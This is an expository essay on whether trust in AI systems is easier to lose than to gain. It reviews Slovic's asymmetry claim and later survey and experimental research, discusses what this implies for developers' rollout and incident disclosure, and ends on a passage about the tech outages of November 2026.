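# Why trust in AI systems is easier to lose than to gain, and what this means for rollout, incident disclosure and judgments of reliability

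## What trust is and what the asymmetry claim says

The asymmetry claim is that trust is easier to destroy than to create. It goes back to the American psychologist Paul Slovic's article *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), which examined why experts and the public kept clashing over the management of hazards such as nuclear power. Slovic saw the conflict as a side effect of participatory democracy, amplified by technological and social changes that steadily eroded trust, rather than a result of public ignorance or irrationality. He wrote that trust usually grows slowly, but "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake".

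If one bad failure cancels the effect of thousands of good answers from an AI system, its developer has a reason to release it slowly and to think hard about how to report what goes wrong, and users have a reason to ask whether their loss of confidence is fair. How far the asymmetry claim is true depends a good deal on what "trust" means and what counts as an event.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

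Research on machines usually takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of how people work with automated systems. They define trust as the attitude that a system or organisation will help a person achieve their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. Someone who can check every output without effort, or who loses nothing if it is wrong, does not need trust. Other researchers define trust as something closer to action. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, use an older definition, in which trust is a tendency to accept vulnerability because one has positive expectations of the other party. Lee and See instead separate the stages between belief and action. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention may or may not lead to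 behaviour.

Reliance is the behaviour: acting on a system's output or using its service, whatever one says about trusting it. Trustworthiness belongs to the other side of the relationship, and consists of the qualities that would justify trust. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, went through the survey research on who people trust about risks and found that a long list of such qualities comes down to roughly three: knowledge and expertise, care and concern, openness and honesty. (Surveys measure how much of these people think they see, of course. A company can seem open and not be.)

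Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Slovic uses "distrust" in the everyday sense of a negative attitude, which may be entirely deserved, and his claim is hard to follow if one reads Lee and See's definition into it.

People can rely heavily on a system they don't trust much. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students about explanations written by people and by AI. One said of AI, "It's terrible at math", but used it anyway because at 2 AM there was nobody else to ask. The students also described the reverse, where they trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking stupid. Whether the first student's low trust in AI is calibrated depends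 on how good the chatbot is at the maths in question. If it is as bad as the student thinks, the distrust is justified and the habit of using it is risky. The habit is fine if the chatbot is good at that maths, but then the student's opinion of it is out of date.

Eight interviews cannot show how common such people are. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) gives a better idea, because the survey organisation NORC asked the same 1,090 American adults about both trust and use in November 2025. Among people who used AI daily in their personal lives, 18% had little trust in the information it provides and 2% had none. Daily users made up 21% of adults, so about one American adult in 25 used AI daily with little or no trust in it. Daily users with at least some trust were four times as common.

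Comparing separate totals makes the gap look wider than this. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, while only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time and another 49% thought they could trust it some of the time. A professor at the university called the contradiction between use and trust striking, but trusting AI some of the time is sensible for someone who uses it for some things.

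However, trust and reliance can change separately. Earlier experiments cited in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system without changing their trust in it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also points out that a count of accepted advice does not show whether people had already reached the same answer alone. A company therefore cannot conclude from steady use after an incident that people still trust its system.

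### What people trust, and when it changes

Trust in AI can also mean trust in a particular system, the company that develops it, the body that regulates it, or AI in general. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found quite different attitudes depending on the question. Two thirds (67%) had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. More adults expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative (40%) than positive (16%). Yet 49% used chatbots, and far more adults thought that chatbots made them better informed (28%) than worse informed (5%).

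A failure can therefore damage trust in one object without damaging trust in others. A wrong sum makes people trust the chatbot less. A company that knew about the fault and hid it also damages trust in itself, even among people who never saw the sum. Sometimes the damage spreads to systems or organisations that had no part in the failure, which researchers call spillover. Trust can also be limited to a single function of a system, which Lee and See call functional specificity. For example, someone might trust a chatbot with grammar but do the arithmetic by hand.

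The asymmetry claim is about changes in trust. Eiser and White distinguish baseline trust, the general level someone holds before anything new happens, from marginal trust, the change that one new event or piece of information causes. In their example, whether you leave your umbrella at home depends on how much you trust weather forecasters in general, and that general level shifts a little depending on whether the last forecast was right. Most polls measure the baseline. A poll that finds low trust in AI is not evidence for Slovic's claim, since trust may be low because it never rose. In Quinnipiac University's polls, trust in AI was low in April 2025 and almost unchanged in March 2026, while the share of people using AI for research rose from 37% to 51%.

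### Slovic's four parts

Slovic gave four reasons why trust should be easier to lose than to gain:

1. Negative events are more visible than positive ones. They tend to be definite incidents, such as an accident, a lie or the discovery of an error, while positive events are often "fuzzy or indistinct".
2. When people notice events of both sorts, the negative ones carry more weight.
3. People regard the sources of bad news as more credible than the sources of good news.
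4. Distrust, once it has started, perpetuates itself, because it keeps people away from experiences that might correct it and colours how they read new events.

Each part could be true without the others. For example, if newspapers reported only accidents but their readers would have given good news equal weight, the first part would be true and the second false. Slovic's own survey, which asked people to react to imaginary news about a nuclear power plant, is mainly evidence about the second part.

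That second part had a predecessor in research on how people judge one another. In 1986 the psychologists Myron Rothbart and Bernadette Park asked judges to rate 150 words for character traits, ranging from very favourable to very unfavourable. The questions included how many instances of behaviour it would take to establish that a person has the trait, and how many to establish that the person does not. *Perceived changes in trait attributions to others and the self* (Sanbonmatsu, Adams and White, 2022) reports that 10 or 11 judges answered each question. Favourable traits needed more instances to confirm and fewer to disconfirm than unfavourable ones. Rothbart and Park concluded that favourable traits "are hard to acquire but easy to lose", and that unfavourable ones are the opposite.

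This is only indirect evidence about how people lose trust. The judges estimated how much evidence they would need, but Rothbart and Park didn't give them that evidence or observe anyone changing their mind. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues didn't observe changes either, but they asked students to recall how often they had changed their minds about other people, on 133 of the same traits. Using the answers of 49 students, they found that favourable impressions had changed more often than unfavourable ones. The correlation was a modest 0.25, so favourableness accounted for about 6% of the variation between traits. For example, students had often revised impressions of politeness, which is easy to disprove, but seldom revised impressions of cruelty, which is hard to disprove. The researchers attribute most of the pattern to how common the behaviour is. Nearly everybody acts honestly most of the time,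 so you learn little about a person from one honest act and a lot from one theft.

Tausch, Kenworthy and Hewstone (2007), in *The confirmability and disconfirmability of trait concepts revisited*, repeated the exercise with two families of traits. They found a strong effect for warmth (roughly, how well disposed someone is towards others) and a weak or absent one for competence. People judge a chatbot mostly on competence. If the result carries over from people to machines, which can't be assumed, the trait research gives more support to the claim that a developer's bad faith is hard to live down than to the claim that a chatbot's wrong answer is.

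### Three claims under one name

The claim that trust is easily lost can mean any of three things: that one failure changes trust more than one success does, that trust ends up too low over a system's whole history, or that lost trust returns slowly or never. People often offer evidence for one of these as evidence for all three, and simple arithmetic shows why they shouldn't.

Suppose that every success raises trust by an amount *u* and every failure lowers it by *d*. The first claim says that *d* is larger than *u*. If a fraction *f* of all events are failures, the average change per event is

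(1 − *f*)*u* − *fd*,

and this is positive whenever *f* is smaller than *u*/(*u* + *d*). Let a failure count ten times as much as a success. Trust still rises on average as long as fewer than one event in eleven is a failure, and a system that fails once in a hundred times gains ground steadily. Real trust has a ceiling and the steps surely vary in size, so this is only a sketch, but it is enough to show that large losses from single failures are compatible with high trust overall.

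Whether the resulting trust is "too low" also depends on how trustworthy the system is. When failures can kill people, a person who gives a failure ten times the weight of a success may still be giving it too little.

In the sketch, ten successes make up for one failure, and a busy chatbot user could have ten successes in a morning. The sketch needs a further assumption to explain why trust would stay low, for example that people stop using the system and so never see its later successes. That could happen even if failures and successes moved trust by equal amounts. Eiser and White make a related objection to the stronger versions of the claim. If people really stopped trusting after one failure, they argue, trust would have disappeared long ago. They note that trust in public institutions instead fell steeply between the 1950s and the 1970s, then levelled off, and in some institutions rose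 again. That history counts against the view that lost trust never returns, but it doesn't affect the first claim, about single events.

### What counts as one success

Even the first claim is harder to test than it looks, because it compares one failure with one success, and successes have no natural unit. Slovic himself asked how many positive events there are in a day of safe operation at a nuclear power plant. The answer could be one, since nothing happened, or it could equally be thousands, counting every valve that held and every reading that an operator took correctly.

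The same puzzle arises with chatbots. Suppose trust in a chatbot rises ten points over a year of a million uneventful answers, then falls ten points in the week after one widely reported failure. Per answer, the failure had a million times the effect of a success. But if we compare the whole year with the bad week, the two changes are equal in size. People's attitudes are the same in both descriptions, so the asymmetry in the first comes entirely from the choice of unit.

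A fair test of the asymmetry has to compare good and bad events that match. Slovic's survey contained some matched pairs, such as news that a plant keeps good records and news that it keeps poor ones. A laboratory task can match events by making every trial the same size, with the machine either right or wrong. The events should also match in severity, so a fatal error should be compared with something like a life saved, not with a million correct spellings. A developer can also turn many unseen successes into one visible piece of news by announcing a policy, such as a rule that staff test every new version before release. Eiser and White suggest that this is often a better way to build trust than publicising particular good outcomes.

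### Errors that nobody notices

The first part of Slovic's account, that failures are more visible than successes, fits nuclear accidents well but chatbots much less well. A wrong answer in fluent prose looks like a right one, and people often ask because they do not know the answer. In the Pew survey, 20% of American adults said they use chatbots for medical advice, which few can check for themselves. In the same survey, 10% were not sure whether they had ever read one of the AI summaries that appear above search results. People who do not know they have read an AI summary cannot blame AI for its mistakes.

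Older machines have also failed without their users noticing. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew did not intervene, and as far as anyone on the bridge could tell, the system was working.

In a hypothetical version of the chatbot case, 2% of a million answers are wrong and users catch one error in ten, so they see 2,000 failures. The other 18,000 errors pass for good answers and, if anything, raise trust a little. Under these conditions, trust can settle well above what the system's reliability warrants, even among people for whom each error they catch lowers trust ten times as much as a success raises it. The visibility argument holds up better for failures that are hard to miss, such as a car crash or a death that reaches the courts and the newspapers.

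## Do bad events change trust more than good ones?

Slovic's evidence that bad events carry more weight came from a survey of 103 students. He and three colleagues asked them to imagine a large nuclear power plant in their community and gave them 45 short pieces of news about it. Of these, 26 were good, such as careful training of employees, and 19 were bad, such as delays to safety inspections. The students said whether each piece would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and rated how strongly on a scale up to 7.

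Slovic reported the share of students who gave the strongest answers, rating the effect on their trust at 6 or 7. That share was 50.0% if the health of people living near the plant was worse than average, and 18.3% if it was better. Counting only extreme answers can exaggerate a gap, because a moderate difference in the average can push many people over the cutoff. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, reanalysed the same data using every answer. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average and good news raised it by 3.07, according to figures in Eiser and White's paper a year later.

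Bad events do change trust more than good ones, but by a ratio of about 1.5 to 1, which is far too small for a single mishap to destroy trust. If real events moved trust in that proportion, trust would still rise on average as long as fewer than about 39% of events were bad.

The effects also varied a good deal between items. In Eiser and White's chart, falsified records and employees drunk on the job damaged trust the most, followed closely by cover-ups and lies to the government. A serious accident that the plant brought under control did less damage than almost any other bad item, including the news that plant officials live far away. The students seem to have reacted more to signs of bad faith or negligence than to accidents themselves, which fits the finding from trait research that warmth is easier to lose than competence. Among the good items, a local board with the power to close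 the plant increased trust the most.

### Do the good and bad events match?

Comparing the two averages is fair only if the good and bad news were equally extreme. Falsified records have no obvious counterpart, because most people take honest records for granted. The nearest items on Slovic's list (no evidence that the plant withholds information, and a plant that operates according to regulations) were among its weakest good news. The gap might have been narrower if the list had included more dramatic good news, such as managers shutting the plant at great cost over a fault that nobody else had noticed.

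Some of the items come in pairs, but one half of a pair can be more informative than the other even when the wording is mirrored. People expect a nuclear plant to have an emergency plan, so they learn almost nothing from hearing that it has one, but hearing that it has none is alarming. The pair about neighbours' health is more balanced in one respect, because average health lies in the middle and the news departs from it in either direction. But a badly run plant could make its neighbours ill, while even a superbly run one is unlikely to make them healthier than average. The students therefore had good reason to learn more about the managers from the bad half of the pair.

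Burns, Pothos and White (2025), in *Dwelling on the bad*, tried to avoid the matching problem. They re-analysed an experiment in which 299 people read one argument for a change in behaviour and one against it, and rated how likely an average American was to make the change. Every argument came first as often as it came second. If people average what they read, the mean rating after one argument should equal the mean rating after two, even if the negative arguments are stronger. The mean should fall if negative arguments gain extra weight when combined with positive ones. It fell by 0.59 points when people had rated the first argument separately, and by 1.00 when they had not. In a version with four arguments, it fell by 0.41 with each additional argument.

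The effects are small, between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations in the two-argument version, and the arguments had nothing to do with trust. The check also assumes that people average the arguments. If they add them instead, stronger negative arguments would lower the final rating even without extra weight, and the matching problem would return. Still, the experiment is some evidence that bad news has more influence when people have to weigh it against good news, as they do when they judge a system with a mixed record.

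### Single events and standing policies

White and Eiser noticed that Slovic's list mixed single events, such as an accident at a plant in another state, with standing policies that cover many events, such as careful selection and training of employees. They sorted the 45 items into these two groups, then ran a second study with new items of their own, using a scale from −3 to +3. The table gives the average size of the changes in trust that Eiser and White report for nuclear power.

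| News about a nuclear plant | Gain from good news | Loss from bad news | Loss divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's data, single events | 2.50 | 5.10 | 2.0 |
| Slovic's data, policies | 3.64 | 4.35 | 1.2 |
| Second study, single events | 0.83 | 1.55 | 1.9 |
| Second study, policies | 1.69 | 1.68 | 1.0 |

Good policies built more trust than good events in both studies, and twice as much in the second. Single bad events reduced trust more than bad policies did in Slovic's data, and almost as much in the second study. The asymmetry between gaining and losing trust therefore applies mostly to events. For policies, it was slight in Slovic's data and absent in the second study, although that study was small (the statistics imply about 36 people, who judged 12 items).

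Eiser and White's explanation is that a policy is better evidence of how a plant will behave than a single event is. One good deed might be luck, but a rule about training affects what the plant does on many occasions. They add that good and bad policies, unlike good and bad events, are about equally vague, which would explain why good policies raise trust about as much as bad ones lower it.

One objection is that policies and events differ in more than how much behaviour they cover. Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023) point out in *Vulnerability or resilience?* that policies concern intentions and procedures, while events are outcomes. Perhaps people react more evenly to good and bad news when it is about intentions. White and Eiser's survey also presented the policies as real, so participants never had to judge whether they were followed. An AI company that announces a rule for testing new models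 still has to persuade people that it follows the rule.

The distinction helps explain a result that otherwise seems to contradict Slovic. For *Trust in the Safety of Tourist Destinations*, Eitzinger and Wiedemann (2008) asked 640 people online how various facts about a destination would affect their trust in its safety. Good news raised trust at least as much as bad news lowered it, and in some cases more. The researchers attributed this to the kind of risk, since tourists take it on by choice, unlike people who live near a nuclear reactor. They also suggest that tourists start with more positive expectations.

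But the good news in the survey was that proper safety measures and conditions were in place, and the bad news was that they weren't. Those are much closer to policies than to accidents, so from White and Eiser's results we would expect rough symmetry whether or not the risk was voluntary. The survey can't separate the two explanations, and it doesn't show that a fatal hotel fire and a year without one affect tourists equally.

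### What people already think of the industry

Slovic's result may have another explanation, because many people already disliked nuclear power before his students saw the list. People may accept news more readily when it fits what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmatory bias. In a group that distrusts an industry, this bias would give bad news more effect than good news, and so would a general negativity bias. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two explanations only by studying people who think well of the industry or have no firm view of it.

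White and Eiser gave people the same 12 items about either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively than nuclear power. For nuclear power, bad news had more effect. For pharmaceuticals, Eiser and White report that good news raised trust more than bad news lowered it. The abstract of White and Eiser's original article makes a narrower claim, that good *policies* had more effect than bad ones in the pharmaceutical industry. Eiser and White also write that single bad events outweighed single good ones in both industries. The reversal is therefore real, but it seems to come from the policies, and it gives a drug company little reason to expect that the public will overlook a particular disaster.

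*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reported two earlier surveys that also found that prior trust matters. People were given good and bad news about the nuclear power industry or the food supply industry, and those who distrusted the industry had less trust than others after either kind of news. That could be because they started with less trust, even if they weighed the news in the same way. The nuclear survey gave stronger evidence, because people with low trust judged bad news to be more informative than good news, and more informative than people with high trust judged it to be. That looks like distrust sustaining itself, the last part of Slovic's account.

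Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tested the two explanations against each other. They asked 396 people in Britain how various events would affect their trust in the regulation of genetically modified (GM) food. Overall, bad events had more impact than good ones, as in Slovic's survey. Because the British public leaned against GM food, the researchers divided people by their existing views. Those with clear views, for or against, interpreted events in line with them, as confirmatory bias predicts. Among people with intermediate views, bad events still had more impact than good ones.

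The simplest reading is that both tendencies exist. They push in the same direction among opponents and against each other among supporters. Among the undecided there is no firm view to confirm, so whatever asymmetry remains has to come from somewhere else, and negativity bias is the obvious candidate. (It could also come from badly matched events, of course. Dividing people by attitude does nothing to make the good news as good as the bad news is bad.)

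A recent experiment gives some reason to doubt that people favour news that fits their existing view. Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, showed 204 employees in Switzerland a video of a job interview in which the candidate answered an accusation that she had sent sensitive information to a whole department. Half saw her apologise and half saw her deny it, and the apology left the better impression. Everyone then learned that she had worked for years to keep a local volleyball club going. If people did favour confirming news, this should have raised trust more among those who already liked her, but it raised trust by a similar amount in both groups.

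I would not put too much weight on this experiment, however, because the impressions it tested were only a few minutes old. Views on nuclear power or GM food have usually had years to become fixed, and are often tied to political loyalties. The experiment's second step also contained no bad news, so it doesn't show whether people who liked the candidate would have discounted a new accusation.

If prior attitudes matter as much as Poortinga and Pidgeon found, surveys about trust in AI will be hard to interpret. The Pew survey found that American opinion of AI's effect on society leans negative, much as British opinion of GM food did. A version of Slovic's survey about an AI company could therefore find that bad news affects Americans' trust much more than good news, even if nobody had a general tendency to give bad news more weight. To test for that tendency, researchers would need to report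 results for undecided people separately.

### Predicted changes and actual changes

Slovic's students read a list that mixed good and bad news, then predicted how much trust they would lose if something happened at an imaginary plant, so the study didn't measure any actual loss of trust. Such predictions may partly reflect how people think a sensible person should feel about falsified records. The later surveys on nuclear power, GM food and tourism also relied largely on imaginary news, so their agreement doesn't remove the problem.

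Some newer experiments measure what people do after something has happened to them. Zhu and colleagues had 138 Chinese students play a two-round game in which a player could take a safe 10 yuan or let a partner decide whether the player got 15 or 8. The partner was a computer program, but the students didn't know that. Players' willingness to take the risk again rose by 0.40 points on a nine-point scale after the partner chose generously, and fell by 1.32 after the partner chose selfishly. The selfish choice had the larger effect even though it left players only 2 yuan worse off than the safe option, while the generous choice left them 5 yuan better off.

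A bad result did not make players more cautious when a lottery decided it instead of a partner. This suggests that players with a partner were reacting to betrayal rather than to losing money. The evidence is thin because each group had only about 35 people and the difference was barely statistically significant. Players also started at about 6 out of 9, which left them more room to fall than to rise.

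In a second experiment, the researchers told 148 other students the odds instead of letting them experience a result. They said the partner had either an 80% or a 20% chance of being generous. Only students who had first guessed 50% took part, so the good and bad news were equally far from what they expected. Willingness to trust the partner rose by 0.73 points after the good news and fell by 0.83 after the bad, a difference well within chance. The same odds produced a clear asymmetry when they described a lottery, so one can't conclude that people always treat statistics evenly. But a company that publishes its system's failure rate may get a more balanced reaction than it would from users who have just experienced a failure.

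The largest set of experiments also finds that bad experiences change trust more than good ones. Annabelle Roberts, Emma Levine and Jane Risen ran 21 studies with nearly 12,000 people, according to *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*, a summary by the McCombs School of Business at Roberts's university. In ten of the studies people exchanged cash in online games, and in the others they read about everyday situations such as asking a co-worker to keep a secret. A bad experience with one person lowered trust in a different person about twice as much as a good experience raised it. The effect on trust in the original partner could be larger or smaller. But people who had played with an algorithm did not become less trusting, even if it had kept all their money. Roberts's explanation is that people do not see these interactions as social and don't lump AI agents together.

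Liang (2026), in *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?*, measured how much 1,973 people in China trusted people in general. One group read a news story about a seller of fried dough sticks who changed his frying oil every day. Another read about a restaurant manager who broke food safety rules by leaving the oil unchanged for a long time, and a third read nothing. Compared with no story, the good story raised trust by 0.23 standard deviations and the bad one lowered it by 0.43. Liang assigned people to the groups at random and registered the prediction in advance, so this is much better evidence of an actual change than a list of imagined reactions.

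The stories are not a convincing match, though. Both concern cooking oil, but breaking the law for a long time is surely further from normal conduct than changing the oil daily. The people also differ, since one is a street food seller and the other a restaurant manager. Liang describes the information as equal in magnitude, but the experiment doesn't test that, for example by asking other readers how unusual each man's behaviour was. The ratio of nearly two to one could mean that bad news carries more weight, or that the bad story was twice as extreme as the good one.

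Good and bad events are even harder to match in size outside the laboratory. Eiser had surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and he and his colleagues surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opinion had moved against nuclear power, including an existing plant about 16 kilometres from them. Eiser and White describe the shift as reliable but modest, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well. The survey measured attitudes to the technology rather than trust in its managers, and there is no good event of Chernobyl's size for comparison. Still, the result makes it harder to believe that trust collapses instantly, at least among people who learn of a distant disaster from the news.

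British trust in the people who manage biotechnology recovered faster than it had fallen. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (James and Marks, 2006) compares three rounds of the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. The share of people with confidence in industry, universities and government on biotechnology fell from 40.19% in 1996 to 34.39% in 1999. Before the 1999 survey, a scientist had said on television that GM potatoes harmed rats, and the press had reported that GM maize pollen might kill butterflies. By 2002 the share had risen to 50.30%, although in 2000 farmers turned out to be growing unapproved GM seed by accident.

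James and Marks had expected trust to recover slowly. Their findings count against the claim that lost trust always returns slowly. They are still consistent with single bad events affecting trust more than single good ones, because news coverage became more positive after 1999 and the feared harms to health did not materialise.

### How later work uses these studies

Recent papers often oversimplify the early surveys. Liang writes that studies consistently find trust easier to destroy than to create, citing Cvetkovich and colleagues, Poortinga and Pidgeon, and White and Eiser without mentioning the conditions each study found. *Interacting with fallible AI*, a study of how people respond to an AI system's errors, also cites Poortinga and Pidgeon for the asymmetry principle but omits their result on prior beliefs. Zhu and colleagues discuss the mixed evidence but describe Rothbart and Park's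 ratings of character traits as part of Slovic's survey.

Other papers describe the evidence correctly. Maliqi and colleagues cite Poortinga and Pidgeon for their finding about prior beliefs. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that trust can be as easy to gain as to lose under some conditions. It adds evidence from eBay, where a seller's first negative feedback causes a sharp drop in sales. A fair comparison would set that drop against the effect of the seller's first positive feedback, not the hundredth.

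Some computer simulations express the claim as a specific ratio. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) calls Slovic's principle validated for robots and gives a ratio of about 1.5, which it credits to a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, while allowing that context may matter. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025), which models partners who both cooperate and compete, treats a ratio of 3 to 1 as validated. It reports a median of 3 across 78,125 settings of its model, but these results describe only the model and are not evidence about people.

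*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for training AI agents in the same kind of situation, also uses the 3 to 1 ratio. Trust runs from 0 to 1. A cooperative act closes 10% of the gap between current trust and full trust, and a betrayal removes 30% of current trust. With trust at 0.5, the gain is 0.05 and the loss is 0.15, a ratio of 3 to 1. At 0.9 the gain is 0.01 and the loss is 0.27, or 27 to 1. At 0.2 the gain is 0.08 and the loss is only 0.06. Once an agent's trust falls below 0.25, it therefore gains more trust from a cooperative act than it loses from a betrayal. In Cvetkovich and colleagues' nuclear survey, by contrast, people with low trust found the bad news more informative.

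## Is bad news believed more readily than good news?

The students in Slovic's survey were told as a fact that managers had falsified the plant's records, and they only had to say how much this would affect their trust. People who read the same thing in a newspaper also have to decide whether to believe it. A report's credibility is how likely people think it is to be true, and its weight is how much it would change their trust if it were true.

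Believing bad news more readily than good news can have the same effect on trust as giving bad news more weight. Suppose a good report and a bad one carry equal weight, so that each would move trust by ten points if people were certain it was true. If people give the bad report a 90% chance of being true and the good one only 60%, the bad report moves trust by nine points on average and the good one by six. That ratio of 1.5 to 1 is about the same as in Slovic's data.

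### Findings of harm and findings of safety

Slovic used animal tests to illustrate his claim about credibility. He and his colleagues had asked people how well animal studies predict a chemical's effects on humans, and found that people had no great confidence in such studies. But people who heard that a study had found a chemical to cause cancer in animals expressed considerable confidence in that study. Slovic added that regulators behave in much the same way, presuming that a chemical that harms animals may harm humans and giving little weight to a study that finds no harm.

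Regulators have a good reason to give more weight to a finding of harm than to a finding of no harm. Suppose a chemical gives a certain cancer to one rat in 50, and rats never get that cancer otherwise. A test on 50 rats will find no cases about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). A clean result is therefore weak evidence of safety, while a single case would prove that the chemical harms rats. Reassuring findings often have this weakness. They mean only that someone looked for harm and found none, so their value depends on how thorough the search was.

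Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2001), in *Better Negative than Positive?*, ran three studies on whether people trust bad news more than good news. In the first, which used made-up information about a food colourant, people trusted results that indicated a health risk more than results that indicated little risk, regardless of how credible the source was. In the second, the greater the risk the research indicated, the more confidence people had in it. The third used animal tests of a food additive, and people again had more confidence in tests that found harm than in tests that found none.

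In these comparisons, the bad news was a definite finding and the good news was a failure to find anything, so people may have trusted the good news less because it was a null result. *Trust in Risky Messages* (White, Pahl and colleagues, 2003) tested this by separating whether the news was good or bad from whether the study found an effect, in an experiment with 235 people. Participants still trusted messages about risk more, so the weakness of null results cannot be the whole explanation. However, only people who already had a negative attitude distrusted the good news.

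In a second experiment, with 252 people, the researchers included messages about a vitamin, an additive that most people like. Participants had more confidence in messages that fitted their attitudes, whether the news was good or bad. Good news also changed their view of the risk more than bad news did. That reversal concerns how much weight people gave the news, while the confidence result concerns how credible they found it. The confidence result matches what the studies of nuclear power and GM food found about prior attitudes and weight. White and colleagues concluded that the apparent preference for bad news may be a preference for news that confirms existing attitudes.

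### The same statistic in two wordings

A stricter test is to word the same fact positively for some people and negatively for others. In *Trusting the Facts*, Lindgren, Lindholm and colleagues (2022) showed members of a Swedish online panel 15 true statistics about climate change, vaccination and immigration, choosing the wording of each at random. For example, some people read that about 25% of the world's animal and plant species are under threat of extinction, and others that about 75% are not. The 2,726 people in the analysis rated how true each statement seemed. When the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, positive wordings scored 0.10 lower than negative ones on average, between a third and two fifths of a standard deviation.

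Prior opinions mattered here too. The gap was 0.19 among people whose views strongly fitted the negative wording and 0.02 among those whose views strongly fitted the positive wording. It did not reverse in the second group, although one would expect it to if people simply believed whatever suited them.

Even these wordings may not match perfectly. A species can be in danger without anyone having noticed, so a careful reader might be right to doubt that 75% are under *no* threat. The clean rat test had the same problem. Averaging over 15 statements helps only if the other statements do not have this problem too.

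One explanation for the gap is that people have learned to associate good news with persuasion. Lindgren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Koch and Peter in which people guessed where statistics came from, and more often attributed positively worded ones to political speeches and negatively worded ones to news reports. If people use wording to guess the source, they should not need to do so once they are told the source. Lindgren and colleagues therefore told half their participants that all the statistics came from the news media. The gap shrank only from 0.11 to 0.10, and no more among people who trusted the media than among those who did not. The habit may persist even when people know the source, or the explanation may be wrong. The test was also weak, because "news media" is a vague source.

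A developer that reports a 3% error rate might therefore seem a little more believable than one that reports 97% accuracy, but its product might also seem less attractive. In another experiment that Lindgren and colleagues cite, people liked the same beef better when the description gave the percentage of lean meat rather than fat.

### The argument from interest

People may also have a good reason to doubt reassuring news, because of who usually provides it. Applied to AI, the argument goes as follows:

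1. A developer gains when people believe that its system is safe, and loses when they believe that it is not.
2. Someone who gains from a claim will sometimes make it when it is false, or without checking.
3. A developer's reassurance is therefore weaker evidence than the same statement from someone with nothing to gain.
4. Admitting a fault is costly, so a developer has little reason to admit one that does not exist.
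5. A developer's admissions are therefore stronger evidence than its reassurances.

Suppose a developer calls its system safe in 90% of the cases where it is safe and in 60% of the cases where it is not. Otherwise, it admits a serious fault. Someone who starts with even odds should be 60% confident that the system is safe after a reassurance, but 80% confident that it is unsafe after an admission. This difference comes entirely from the developer's reluctance to admit faults, not from any bias towards bad news.

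Surveys suggest that people take a source's interests into account. In two postal surveys that Eiser and White describe, one on mobile phones and one on redeveloping old industrial land, people trusted scientists and doctors much more than businesses and government. They also trusted friends and family, even though they thought their friends knew less than they did about the risks of mobile phones. This may be because friends rarely make money from selling phones, but Eiser and White's explanation is that people were really answering whether they trust their friends in general.

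The fourth premise is the weakest. A company can admit a small fault to look candid or to draw attention away from a larger one. AI companies may even benefit from warning that a model is dangerous, because a dangerous model sounds powerful. An admission deserves extra belief only if it harms the company more than it helps.

### Who gains from bad news

The argument covers what developers say about themselves, but much of the bad news about AI comes from other people with interests of their own. Rivals want the developer's customers, people who sue it want damages, and news media want readers. A rival might call the system unsafe in 90% of cases where it is unsafe and 60% of cases where it is safe. Its accusation then deserves no more belief than the developer's reassurance did. But if the rival concedes that the system is safe, people should be 80% confident that it is.

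So the argument is a reason to believe statements that go against the speaker's own interests, rather than bad news in general. Such statements can be good news when they come from a critic. Some critics also have reasons to be careful. A plaintiff eventually has to produce evidence in court, and a rival that spreads alarm about AI may also reduce trust in its own products.

People seem to distrust good news for reasons beyond who provides it. If the source were the only reason, the gap that Siegrist and Cvetkovich found between good and bad news should have been wider for less credible sources, and it was not. That isn't conclusive, because a credible source can still be self-interested, such as a respected scientist with industry funding.

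### The outages of November 2026

A week of computer failures in November 2026 is a useful test, because both the people offering reassurance and some of those spreading alarm had something to gain. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) describe the failures in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article. Microsoft's email and office services failed on November 11. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. By November 17, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had all had failures. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

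Many people were not convinced. In Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, a poll published on November 24, 46% of American voters thought the failures were part of a coordinated cyberattack. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) found that 65% were worried about major cyberattacks. This is weaker evidence of disbelief, since people can worry about a future attack without thinking one has just happened.

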